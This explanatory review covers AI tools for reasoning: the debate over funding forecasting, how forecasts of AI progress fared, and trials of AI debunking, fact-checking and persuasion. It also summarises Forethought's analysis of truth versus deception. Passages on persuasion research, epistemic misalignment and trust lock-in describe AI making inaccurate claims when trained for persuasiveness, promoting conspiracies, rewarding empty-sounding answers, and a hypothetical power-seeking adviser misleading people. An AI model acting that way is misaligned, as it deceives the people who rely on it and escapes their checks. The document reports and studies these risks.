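A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, sympathised with Abramovitch but thought he had lumped together four kinds of spending: making forecasts more accurate, spreading the practice through new platforms, getting influential institutions to forecast for themselves, and producing forecasts that anyone can use. The grantmaker, a superforecaster, no longer saw much point in improving accuracy, because no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one.

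The third kind looked better. Founders Pledge had paid to start a forecasting practice at a think tank that works on international security. Nearly everyone the grantmaker interviewed about it valued the process of writing useful questions, bringing disagreements into the open, and making analysts' judgements comparable, and saw good forecasts as a by-product. Aguirre had similarly said that the useful part of Metaculus was working out what to ask. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that forecasting has not spread widely because it makes people better at the questions they already track but barely affects how they choose them.

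A commenter who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested estimating the benefit of forecasts by multiplying an organisation's budget by the share that forecasts inform and by how much more effective they make that share. If an agency that spends $1 billion a year used forecasts for 2% of it, or $20 million, and the forecasts made that spending 5% more effective, they would be worth $1 million a year. The commenter was sure that organisations spending more than $100 billion a year in total had some interest in forecasts, but thought the vast majority would do nothing substantive with them. Nobody in the discussion could cite a randomised trial of forecasts' effect on decisions, although this commenter was working on one.

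Others defended the spending for its side effects. Several successful forecasters went on to do influential work on AI, and a lawyer said that doing well on Metaculus had led to an opportunity at the research group Epoch AI. Abramovitch's side replied that talented people would probably have done well anyway. Another commenter pointed to the 2016 US election, when some news outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning. Outlets now publish more sensible odds, which the commenter credited mostly to prediction markets. That would be an improvement in public reasoning, though pollsters and journalists also had their own reasons to learn from 2016.

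### Whether the criticism applies to AI tools

Rosenberg's main hope was that AI would soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. Alexander wrote in November that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At $5,000 a question, an office with $10,000 can ask two questions. At a hundredth of that price, it can ask 200 and discard those that turn out not to matter, so picking the right question at the start matters much less. Rosenberg added that officials could give the AI confidential documents, which the institute had heard was especially important to them.

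But cost can't have been the only obstacle. Anyone can read the forecasts on Metaculus for free, and Aguirre still found little use for them in planning. Cheaper AI forecasts help officials who have a specific question and would act on the answer, but not those who wouldn't have looked at a forecast anyway. Vaintrob at Forethought had already worried that people would regret how slowly institutions move, and cheaper forecasts don't make a ministry change how it works.

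AI might even remove the part of forecasting that people found useful. Harford compares an AI forecast to a chatbot's essay, where the person who typed the prompt misses the thinking that drafting requires. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. If the think tank's staff were right that the process matters more than the number, an official who simply gets "37%" from a machine misses the main benefit.

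This objection applies much more to AI forecasters than to some other tools in Coefficient Giving's call. A minister's staff could use a question decomposer to work through a vague worry and stay involved in the thinking. The call favoured forecasting, but the dispute gives more support to the tools used closest to a decision.

Several companies now sell something closer to advice. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes forecasts of what a choice will cause, for someone like a policymaker deciding whether to back a pause in AI training. As with the carbon tax, an ordinary conditional forecast can mistake a correlation for an effect. FutureSearch therefore limits its product to decisions that one person will make soon, that are hard to undo, and about which the forecaster knows everything relevant. Such a decision should reveal little that the forecaster didn't already know,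 and it should stay in force long enough to have effects.

A grantmaker choosing whether to fund a laboratory comes close to meeting the conditions, but the minister with the carbon tax doesn't, because parliament has to vote and the next government can repeal the tax. The method therefore seems to suit the people who fund forecasting better than it suits most of the officials they wanted to help.

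Abramovitch also argued that if AI systems are going to use forecasts, they will make them too, so donors can leave forecasting to them. This is the bitter lesson again, and it is persuasive about accuracy but less so about adoption, which could take an institution years however good the systems become.

### How forecasts of AI itself turned out

Alexander observes that politicians are hard to convince, while effective altruists and the overlapping rationalist community, which is devoted to clear reasoning, readily take forecasts seriously. These two groups are also the most involved in AI safety, so forecasts of AI progress could quickly affect policy work and grants. But Todd found that good forecasters have mostly underestimated that progress. The table compares some of the predictions with results up to October 2026.

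| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
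| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Specialists also forecast AI's progress in mathematics poorly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years after the survey.

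Todd attributes the errors partly to two ways of reading trends. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. They actually follow a curve on which going from 10% to 20% is the same size of step as going from 2% to 4%, so a forecaster who expects a score of 10% to rise next to 12% will guess far too low.

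The misses are less damning than the list suggests, because most of them happened for the same reason, which is that progress stayed on the faster trend. They are closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones. Todd's table of errors also leaves out forecasters who did well. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in one survey for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same survey was about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

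Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes off very quickly, alarmed many readers in 2025, and Abramovitch expected its aggressive predictions to make AI safety researchers look foolish. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Even so, Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, ahead of the superforecasters.

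Both sides of the spring dispute can cite these results. Abramovitch can point out that the field's best forecasters were wrong on the subject that now justifies most of its funding. AI forecasters have made the same mistake, so they don't yet solve this problem. Rosenberg can answer that people know who was wrong only because somebody wrote the predictions down, and his institute's panel on AI is trying to identify the forecasters who do best on this subject. Eli Lifland, who runs a yearly survey of AI predictions, sees its purpose the same way and doesn't expect people to base important decisions directly on its numbers. He considered running the 2026 survey a borderline decision, although setting it up took him only 18 hours.

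It takes a year or two to build a record that shows whom to trust, so someone who relied on the superforecasters in 2025 to plan for 2026 would have learned of the mistake only after making the plans.

### Who pays in late 2026

Coefficient Giving remains a likely source of large grants. Although Abramovitch was happy to see the fund close, he expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027.

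In 2026, EA Funds, a group of charitable funds within the Centre for Effective Altruism, launched the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million, and is trying to raise much more. The fund focuses on AI safety and AI governance, and lists forecasting as a field that supports them. It typically makes grants of less than $150,000, expects to make few above $300,000, and promises quarterly reports on what it funds and why. The $1 million is about a sixteenth of what the Forecasting Fund reportedly granted in 2025, and it has to cover all of the new fund's subjects.

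EA Funds is targeting very early projects because it thinks there will soon be too few organisations to fund, rather than too little money. It cites an estimate that people made rich by AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American philanthropy. If even a little of that went to forecasting, the closure of a $16 million programme would hardly matter.

The new fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 small grants since 2017. The old fund's managers are sending up to three-quarters of their remaining money mainly through Lightcone Commons, the platform that also takes applications for the Epistemics Fund. According to *Closing the LTFF*, evaluators rank projects, each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how closely, and funders who want the same project split the cost. The organisers expected to give out $15–25 million in the first round,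 with further rounds about every three months. The funders include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who is also Coefficient Giving's main donor, so applicants rejected by Coefficient Giving may find the same donor behind Lightcone Commons, and vice versa.

The funds most likely to pay for forecasting now focus mainly on transformative AI. A team that wants to predict AI's effect on biological weapons fits them well, but one that wants to help a finance ministry judge a carbon tax, the kind of use Coefficient Giving had in mind when it issued its call, will have a harder time justifying a grant.

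## 2024 to 2026: what trials of AI help with reasoning have found

None of the people who argued about the forecasting fund could cite a randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions. But researchers have run many trials of an earlier step, forming accurate beliefs. They give some people an AI tool and others something different, then check whose beliefs end up closer to the truth.

### Forecasting with an assistant

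In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people on 21 November 2023 to forecast six numbers for the end of the year, such as the price of a dollar in roubles and how many migrants would cross the Mediterranean in December. Everyone could consult a chatbot. Some got GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and others got the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group got an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

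Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo helped. On a scale that allows for differences between the questions, the average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24% smaller) and 0.64 with the deliberately bad one (28% smaller).

Surprisingly, the bad assistant did as well as the good one, even though it overestimated the number of migrants by 471% when the researchers asked both directly, compared with 20% for the good one. A question about Bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of the network's computing power, explains much of this. Some people seem to have given Bitcoin's price instead, which is a far smaller number, and the bad assistant happened to steer its users towards larger numbers. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. But the researchers dropped the question only after seeing the data, so this is weaker evidence than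 the main result.

Even then, the bad assistant helped. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. But the trial does not isolate the cause, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out. The trial also had no group that worked without a chatbot, and it did not test whether people forecast better afterwards without help.

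AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, so it matters more whether a person adds anything to the AI's own forecast. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a small pilot study of this question. In its main part, 78 adults in Berkeley worked in teams of three on questions from the betting site Polymarket that settled between November 2025 and January 2026. Twelve teams had no AI, and the other fourteen each had one of four models. Each person entered their own forecast, and Ming then sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

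| Who made the forecast | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| The betting market | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged a score of about 0.136, where lower is better. This was hardly better than the 0.147 of people without AI and much worse than the models alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Ming thinks they used it to reinforce what they already believed.

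Nine people did about as well as the market, which is encouraging, but they also scored much higher than the others on curiosity, humility and the ability to see other points of view. Ming did not assign people to different ways of using the AI, so these nine might have done well however they had used it. The analysis also treats teammates as independent, although they had discussed the same questions, and nine people could come from as few as three teams. People who adopted the AI's answers scored much worse than the AI, which is strange. The pilot justifies little beyond a larger trial, which Ming is preparing.

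In a side experiment, 30 people used a small model that Ming had retrained to ask questions and withhold answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with 21% in the main group, but users rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10. If the low ratings hold up, companies will have little reason to sell tools that make people think, which is an argument for charitable funding.

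### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known result comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. An AI summarized the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. Those who gave at least 50 stayed in the study. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, about eight minutes in all, and participants rated the sentence again. A control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated.

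Confidence in the theories fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale, against 2% of the control group. The researchers found no significant fading after ten days or two months, even when they assumed that everyone who failed to reply had gone back to their old belief. Many psychologists had thought that people hold such theories because the theories meet emotional needs, in which case facts should hardly change their minds.

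In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in a notice from the journal's publisher that the screening rules in the paper did not match those used in the analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. They maintain that the findings stand, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The detailed figures above are the original ones and may change slightly.

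Replications are better evidence than a reanalysis, and there are now several. The same three researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, tested 2,193 more Americans in *Just the Facts* (2026). In one of its two experiments, which used GPT-5.2, confidence fell by 14.6 points, against 1.4 in the control group. The difference of about 13 points is within the range of the 2024 results, although GPT-5.2 is a far more capable model. The samples and prompts differed, which could hide some improvement, but these results show no sign that general progress in AI has made debunking more effective.

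The other experiment, with GPT-4, changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which ones matter.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
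| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the standard one. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than half the standard effect, so some of the other features may matter a little.

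In the GPT-5.2 experiment, a single message that answered the participant's own arguments kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. This is encouraging for tools that can't hold a conversation, such as a fact-check under a post or a paragraph in a minister's briefing. But *Just the Facts* measured belief only immediately after the chat, so the evidence that the effect lasts still comes from 2024 research.

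Other trials have varied the subject, the model and what people were told:

- Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human.
- *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* used Claude Sonnet 4 and told some people that it was an AI and others that it was human. Beliefs fell despite the AI label, not because of it.
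- Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking to the AI reduced their confidence more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong.
- Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the method to one of the oldest families of such theories.
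- Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried it on theories that were only just emerging. The cases included the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk, according to Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-wrote at least four of these five studies, so the findings are less independent than they look. The AI was always told to argue against the conspiracy theory, and the researchers counted any loss of confidence in it as success. This approach is reasonable for a theory like the faked moon landing, but it doesn't show that people became better at telling real conspiracies from imaginary ones.

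### Fact-checking notes on X

Participants in those experiments were paid volunteers, but Community Notes offer a test with people who weren't taking part in a study. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts.

X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. It published 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of those written by people, and rejected 1.1% of the AI's notes as unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of the human notes. But X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so where a post had both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note got 51 ratings and the median AI note got 22, and X's formula lowers the scores of notes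 with few ratings.

Li and Bakker therefore analyzed the 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The gap was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Raters tended to describe the AI's notes as more neutral and better sourced. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes still scored slightly higher, but the difference in how many would have been published was not statistically significant.

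X's own AI writer has since become the largest on the platform. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that in June 2026 the AI writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while using 22% of the ratings. For the same number of ratings, it got nearly four times as many notes published as other writers did, partly because the program deletes notes that do badly early on, before they use up more ratings. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had only AI-written notes.

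People accept AI fact-checks on a large scale, but they vote on whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true. X's AI writer learns from past votes which notes raters will approve. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after it received a note. Neither they nor Li and Bakker asked readers what they believed before and after seeing a note.

### Helping groups agree

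In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a trial of an AI mediator in *Science*. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. The AI drafted a statement that it predicted the group would support, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it. The 5,734 participants generally preferred its statements to those that human mediators wrote, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views often moved closer together. The team got similar results from an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

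By contrast, talking to a chatbot alone left the partisan gap unchanged in *DeliberationBench*, though the two trials differ in too many ways to show why.

Agreement is useful for the negotiating tools Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt proposed, but a group can agree on a mistake. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is more directly about accuracy. It put people in chat rooms with other people, or with arguments written by two language models, without telling them which. People corrected their judgements through such debate, but weaker models did not. The paper also cites an experiment by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and models did better than groups of either alone.

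### What makes AI persuasive

In most trials so far, researchers gave the AI a true position to defend. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

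The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, not far below the 79% in *Just the Facts*. But political opinions moved back faster than conspiracy beliefs. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept only 36% to 42% of the change.

Offering a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies, which included moral appeals and storytelling. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Debunking works through the same mechanism, but here many of the facts were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Another AI checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well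 with those of professional fact-checkers.

They also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, would be inaccurate. The average version made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about 0.9, were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more convincing. More likely, the false claims appear because a model that has to produce many supporting facts runs out of good ones. A careful tool therefore needn't be less persuasive than a careless one that makes the same number of claims. But a company that trains its chatbot to be convincing may make it less accurate without meaning to. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected open models' replies for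 persuasiveness, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, reversed the debunking experiment and had an AI argue for conspiracy theories. The AI was no less persuasive when it misled people than when it informed them. Debunking still had some advantages. It led more people to change their minds by a large amount, a later correction could undo the harm from the misleading AI, and only debunking had much effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. A model told to use only accurate information was much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. So the good results of 2024 depended heavily on what the researchers told the AI to do, and users usually can't see such instructions.

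### Relying on the AI too much

An accurate tool can still leave its users worse at judging for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged claims about 21 percentage points more accurately while an AI helped them. But when tested on new claims without help straight after each session, they were 15.3 points worse by the fourth week, mostly because they missed more fakes. Tests before each session showed no significant change, so this may be a temporary loss of vigilance rather than a lasting loss of skill.

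A rough calculation shows how this could matter. Suppose someone checks a share s of the claims they meet with the AI and gains 21 points on those, but does 15.3 points worse on all the rest. They come out ahead only if

21s > 15.3(1 − s)

so s has to be above 42%. This takes the worst estimate and assumes that the drop lasts all day, so the real threshold is probably lower. But it suggests that a tool people use only now and then could do harm, while one that runs all the time, as in some of Forethought's sketches, might not.

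*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". Users became more sceptical when they could verify the answers, which supports designs that link each claim to its source.

AI tools can be less effective when people distrust them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less convincing when correcting popular misconceptions about economics if people had been led to see it as biased. A reader of Forethought's newsletter had feared this would happen with tools built on commercial models. The effect may be limited, though. In three debunking experiments pooled by Costello and colleagues, people with little trust in AI still became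 about 11 points less confident in their conspiracy theory.

### From beliefs to decisions

These trials support link 3 of the chain, that the tool tracks the truth, fairly well where evidence is plentiful and the developer has told the AI to be accurate. They give it little support where the facts are in dispute. They also show that accurate tools can correct people's beliefs, which is a necessary part of link 5.

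For link 4, evidence of real use comes mainly from Community Notes, where ordinary users vote on notes without pay. In the other trials, using the tool was part of the task. Schoenegger and colleagues required participants to open the chatbot and excluded those who never talked to it. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people outside a study will sit through long political conversations with an AI. None of these trials tested whether ministers, senior officials or executives would use such tools.

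The trials also don't show that people later made better decisions. Participants moved a slider, gave a number or voted on a note, and nothing in their lives depended on their answers. A government decision has to pass through several departments, each with its own interests, and any of them can ignore good advice. Improved accuracy in a laboratory is therefore not evidence that governments or companies will make better decisions.

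The closest research in real organisations is on routine business planning. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment that measured how accurately a retailer's staff predicted demand when working with AI. A retailer finds out within weeks whether it ordered too much and can compare its branches, whereas a finance ministry weighing a carbon tax has no such quick feedback and no equivalent branches to compare.

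## 2026: whether better AI tools favour truth over deception

The trials so far compare people who have an AI tool with people who don't, so they can't show what happens once everyone has AI, including people who want to mislead others. A fact-checker that corrects beliefs in an experiment may achieve much less when the same technology is also producing thousands of false stories. In spring 2026 Forethought examined this question of differential benefit in *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, and concluded that AI could end up favouring either truth or deception.

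Forethought thinks finding out the truth could become easier than lying if AI tools that help people answer questions and share knowledge spread. This hope is behind the design sketches. AI can think more cheaply and quickly than people, so it can work through questions that would take too many people too long. It also knows more than any one person and can pass specialists' knowledge to others who need it. For example, a rural doctor might learn of a drug interaction that only a few pharmacologists understand.

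The bad effects are harms that nobody intends. Technology may change so fast that even people with the best tools can't follow events. Machines will write and pass on more of what people read, which helps attention-grabbing ideas spread faster than accurate ones. AI can fill hard-to-check subjects with plausible mistakes, and as fake videos improve, people will have less reason to believe real ones. People who leave their thinking to AI may also lose the skill, a risk that the trials of reliance on AI have begun to measure.

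Some AI deception could be deliberate. A government could send each citizen propaganda written for that person, or release a friendly chatbot with a slight bias and let people talk to it for hours a day. It could bury an inconvenient report under hundreds of readable ones, or have AI monitor everybody's messages until people are afraid to discuss certain ideas. Forethought expects AI to make manipulation easier, because changing a few AI systems that everyone consults is simpler than winning over millions of people. A company that uses its own profits as a training signal may also bias its chatbot's answers without noticing.

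### Why an early lead might grow

Forethought's main reason for urgency is that a shift in either direction may reinforce itself. Finnveden had already described the downward loop, in which people with poor judgement can't tell which methods deserve trust. Cults exploit this when they have members move in together and cut off relatives who ask questions. AI adds other loops. Developers train new models on text that older models helped to write, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. The first popular assistants also shape what people expect, which affects what companies can sell later.

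Such loops usually slow down because spreading lies takes work and willing helpers, and because people who lose trust in one source find other ways to check claims. But AI can do the work without willing helpers, and it may change things faster than people and institutions can adapt.

A toy model shows what the argument depends on. Let x be the distance from ordinary conditions, positive if people understand the world better than usual and negative if they understand it worse. Suppose each year multiplies that distance by a:

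x after n years = x × aⁿ

If a small early advantage is multiplied by a = 1.2 each year, it is about six times as large after ten years. If a is 0.8, because people adapt faster than the advantage reinforces itself, only about a tenth of it is left. Early work on epistemics has lasting effects only if a is at least 1. Forethought gives historical examples of self-reinforcement, such as the Scientific Revolution, but doesn't estimate how strong it will be, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that in advance.

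Epistemic decline may reinforce itself more easily than improvement. In one of Forethought's sketches, employees have similar AI filter bubbles, so whole institutions develop a distorted view that no manager chose, and regulators act too late. In a more hopeful sketch, people routinely trace where claims come from, and politicians respond with subtler language. Forethought thinks tracing claims would still be a large improvement, because a claim's origin is hard to fake.

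A false claim might cost a cent to invent and a dollar to check, whereas signing a genuine photograph costs almost nothing. This difference in cost favours the epistemic stack's approach of proving what is genuine instead of looking for fakes.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that people also have to want the truth, and suggested treating good beliefs as roughly the product of willingness and ability. Suppose AI doubles people's ability to find things out, from 0.3 to 0.6 on some scale, while fakes halve their willingness to try, from 0.6 to 0.3. The product stays at 0.18. The reader thought fakes might do most of their harm by convincing people, correctly, that it is hard to tell what is real. People then give up and believe whatever their own side believes, and better checking tools do little to help them.

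### When AI does the building

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published in April, Forethought considered what changes once AI does most of the research and programming behind epistemic tools. Around 2024 the main obstacle was model quality. By 2026 many useful tools could probably have run on existing models, but nobody had built them. Once AI can build them, the scarce inputs will be computing power, users' trust and ground truth.

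Human judgement can substitute for ground truth, but it will take up a growing share of the work. A project that now needs 1,000 hours of programming and 100 hours of expert judging spends about 9% of its time on judging. If AI cuts the programming time to almost nothing, judging will take up nearly all of the remaining time, and developers will be tempted to do less of it.

Making tools easier to build also removes a safeguard. A good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, and Forethought thinks responsible groups tend to have more of both. If building one mainly takes computing power instead, anyone who can pay can do it.

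Scarce ground truth leads to epistemic misalignment. Imagine that a company trains an AI philosopher by rewarding answers that people find illuminating. Of 100 answers, 30 contain a real insight and 70 only sound deep. The raters like 80% of the insightful answers and 40% of the empty ones, so they approve 24 insightful answers and 28 empty ones. The training then rewards empty answers slightly more often than insightful ones, and neither the raters nor the company can tell.

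Forethought illustrates the possible damage with a decision about digital minds. Leaders who trusted such an adviser might hand the future to machines that feel nothing, or mistreat machines that can suffer, and later events might never reveal the mistake. This could happen even if the adviser didn't want power. If it did, it could mislead people most easily on questions they can't check.

Trust lock-in can happen even where the truth is available. In a piece of speculative fiction set in 2028, Trump supporters, the far left and people in the middle each rely on their own reasoning AI. A more accurate system exists, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and the Trump supporters' system has become very good at making its users distrust the more accurate one. Public tests show which system is best, but few people care. In the end, most people with significant resources are permanently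 attached to one system.

Forethought suspects that the likelier route involves no manipulation, only an early, mediocre tool that wins users before better ones exist and an owner with commercial reasons to let it promote itself and disparage rivals. Another newsletter reader told Forethought that the first dominant systems might act as institutions long before anyone recognised them as such, because they would shape people's judgements in advance. Something like this may be starting on X, whose own AI writer produced about half of all published Community Notes in June 2026. X also controls which posts its rivals' note writers receive.

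Forethought compares three kinds of tool, which differ in what they lack:

| Tool | Ground truth | Trust | Main concern | Suggested work now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Good for short-range questions | A public record of accuracy should win it | Few serious ones yet | Data, such as models trained only on text from before a set date |
| Tracking misinformation | Depends on editorial judgement | May go to the wrong tool | Trust lock-in | Open methods and an early start |
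| Conceptual research | Extremely scarce | May come too easily | Epistemic misalignment | Training methods that there is reason to think lead towards the truth |

Forethought thinks investors are probably already interested in forecasting. But very trusted forecasters would create a new problem. If an AI forecast a 40% chance that a bank would collapse and depositors believed it, they would withdraw their money and the bank would probably fail.

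Forethought also worries about "epistemic power concentration". A firm that predicts markets better than its rivals makes money, buys more computing power and then predicts them even better. A reader told Forethought that this would become a wasteful gamble, since no firm knows what its rivals are spending or whether current AI can win the contest.

In its essay on the good, the bad and the ugly, Forethought left open whether the powerful would also be misinformed. Their AI systems might learn from the same polluted information as everyone else's, or they might keep accurate tools for themselves and leave others misinformed for as long as it suited them. Private trading systems are a small example of the second possibility.

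### Testing the remedies

Forethought wants advocates to persuade organisations with plenty of computing power that epistemic tools matter, and names AI companies, major philanthropic funders and governments. The timing was poor because its article appeared two days after Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund ended. Companies and governments can afford the computing, but both have reasons to influence the tools' answers.

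Forethought admits that few organisations have both the money and the right incentives. As a compromise, it proposes that smaller, more disinterested groups test what the large ones build. This is probably its most practical proposal, because testing costs much less than building and ForecastBench has already shown how an outside group can do it. The approach works less well when there is less ground truth to test against.

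Some data takes human time to collect, so AI won't speed up the collection much, and Forethought suggests starting now. Researchers could gather expert judgements about which decisions were wise, or record their own discussions so that AI can later learn how they work. A more ambitious idea is "self-play", in which a system improves by competing with itself, as Go programs do. Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who won, and nobody has found an equivalent way to judge philosophy.

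Early adoption of good tools seems to risk trust lock-in. Forethought replies that some tool will come first anyway, and that it would be bad if the people who worry about lock-in left the field to those who don't. This is convincing where a worse tool is already on its way. Otherwise, the early tool could itself become the mediocre incumbent, unless its users can easily move their records elsewhere.

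Forethought also wants tools that outsiders can inspect, so that an audit can settle disputes about which ones to trust. An audit can show that a tool followed its stated method and didn't favour its owner, which helps prevent lock-in among people who trust the auditor. It can't show that the method leads to the truth on questions where nobody knows the answer. Forethought calls for more research on that problem and concedes that it has no clear picture of a solution.

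### The feedback objection

In the spring essay, Forethought's central hope is that cheap, knowledgeable AI will be a great help. One commenter in the online discussion replied that such AI already exists and has been surprisingly little help outside fields like coding and mathematics. For example, the commenter couldn't give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field, ask it to think hard about whether the conclusions were reasonable, and trust the answer. AI seemed to the commenter to be getting better at this imperceptibly, if at all, while it improved rapidly at mathematics and coding.

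This is because of how companies train models. In "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A model can practise this way millions of times on code or formal proofs, but nobody can write a program that checks a moral theory or a twenty-year strategy.

Manipulation is a skill that gets fast feedback, because a chatbot's user agrees or disagrees within minutes. A company can therefore easily train for flattery and plausible arguments, even by accident. The commenter expected companies to extend this kind of training wherever they could, to the hard sciences, engineering and short practical tasks, and expected philosophy, long-range strategy and even economics to fall behind.

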